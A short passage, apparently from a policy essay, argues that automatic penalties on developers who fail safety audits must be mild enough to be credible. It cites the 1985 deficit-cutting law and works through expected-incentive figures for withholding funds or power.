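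Automatic penalties also have to be mild enough that the government won't weaken or repeal them when they are about to apply. In 1985 Congress passed a law that would cut federal spending automatically if the deficit exceeded set targets. Congress loosened the targets two years later and replaced the system in 1990, when the cuts would have been severe. The government would probably also weaken or drop a clause that evicted a developer from a $100 billion campus the first time a developer failed an audit.

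A smaller penalty can therefore be more effective. With the audit in the example, threatening to withhold $1 billion gives a developer a $140 million incentive to comply if it sees a 40 per cent chance that officials will follow through. Threatening to withhold $600 million gives it a $189 million incentive if it puts that chance at 90 per cent. The Department of Energy might improve safety more by pausing the next gigawatt of power than by threatening to take back the whole site.
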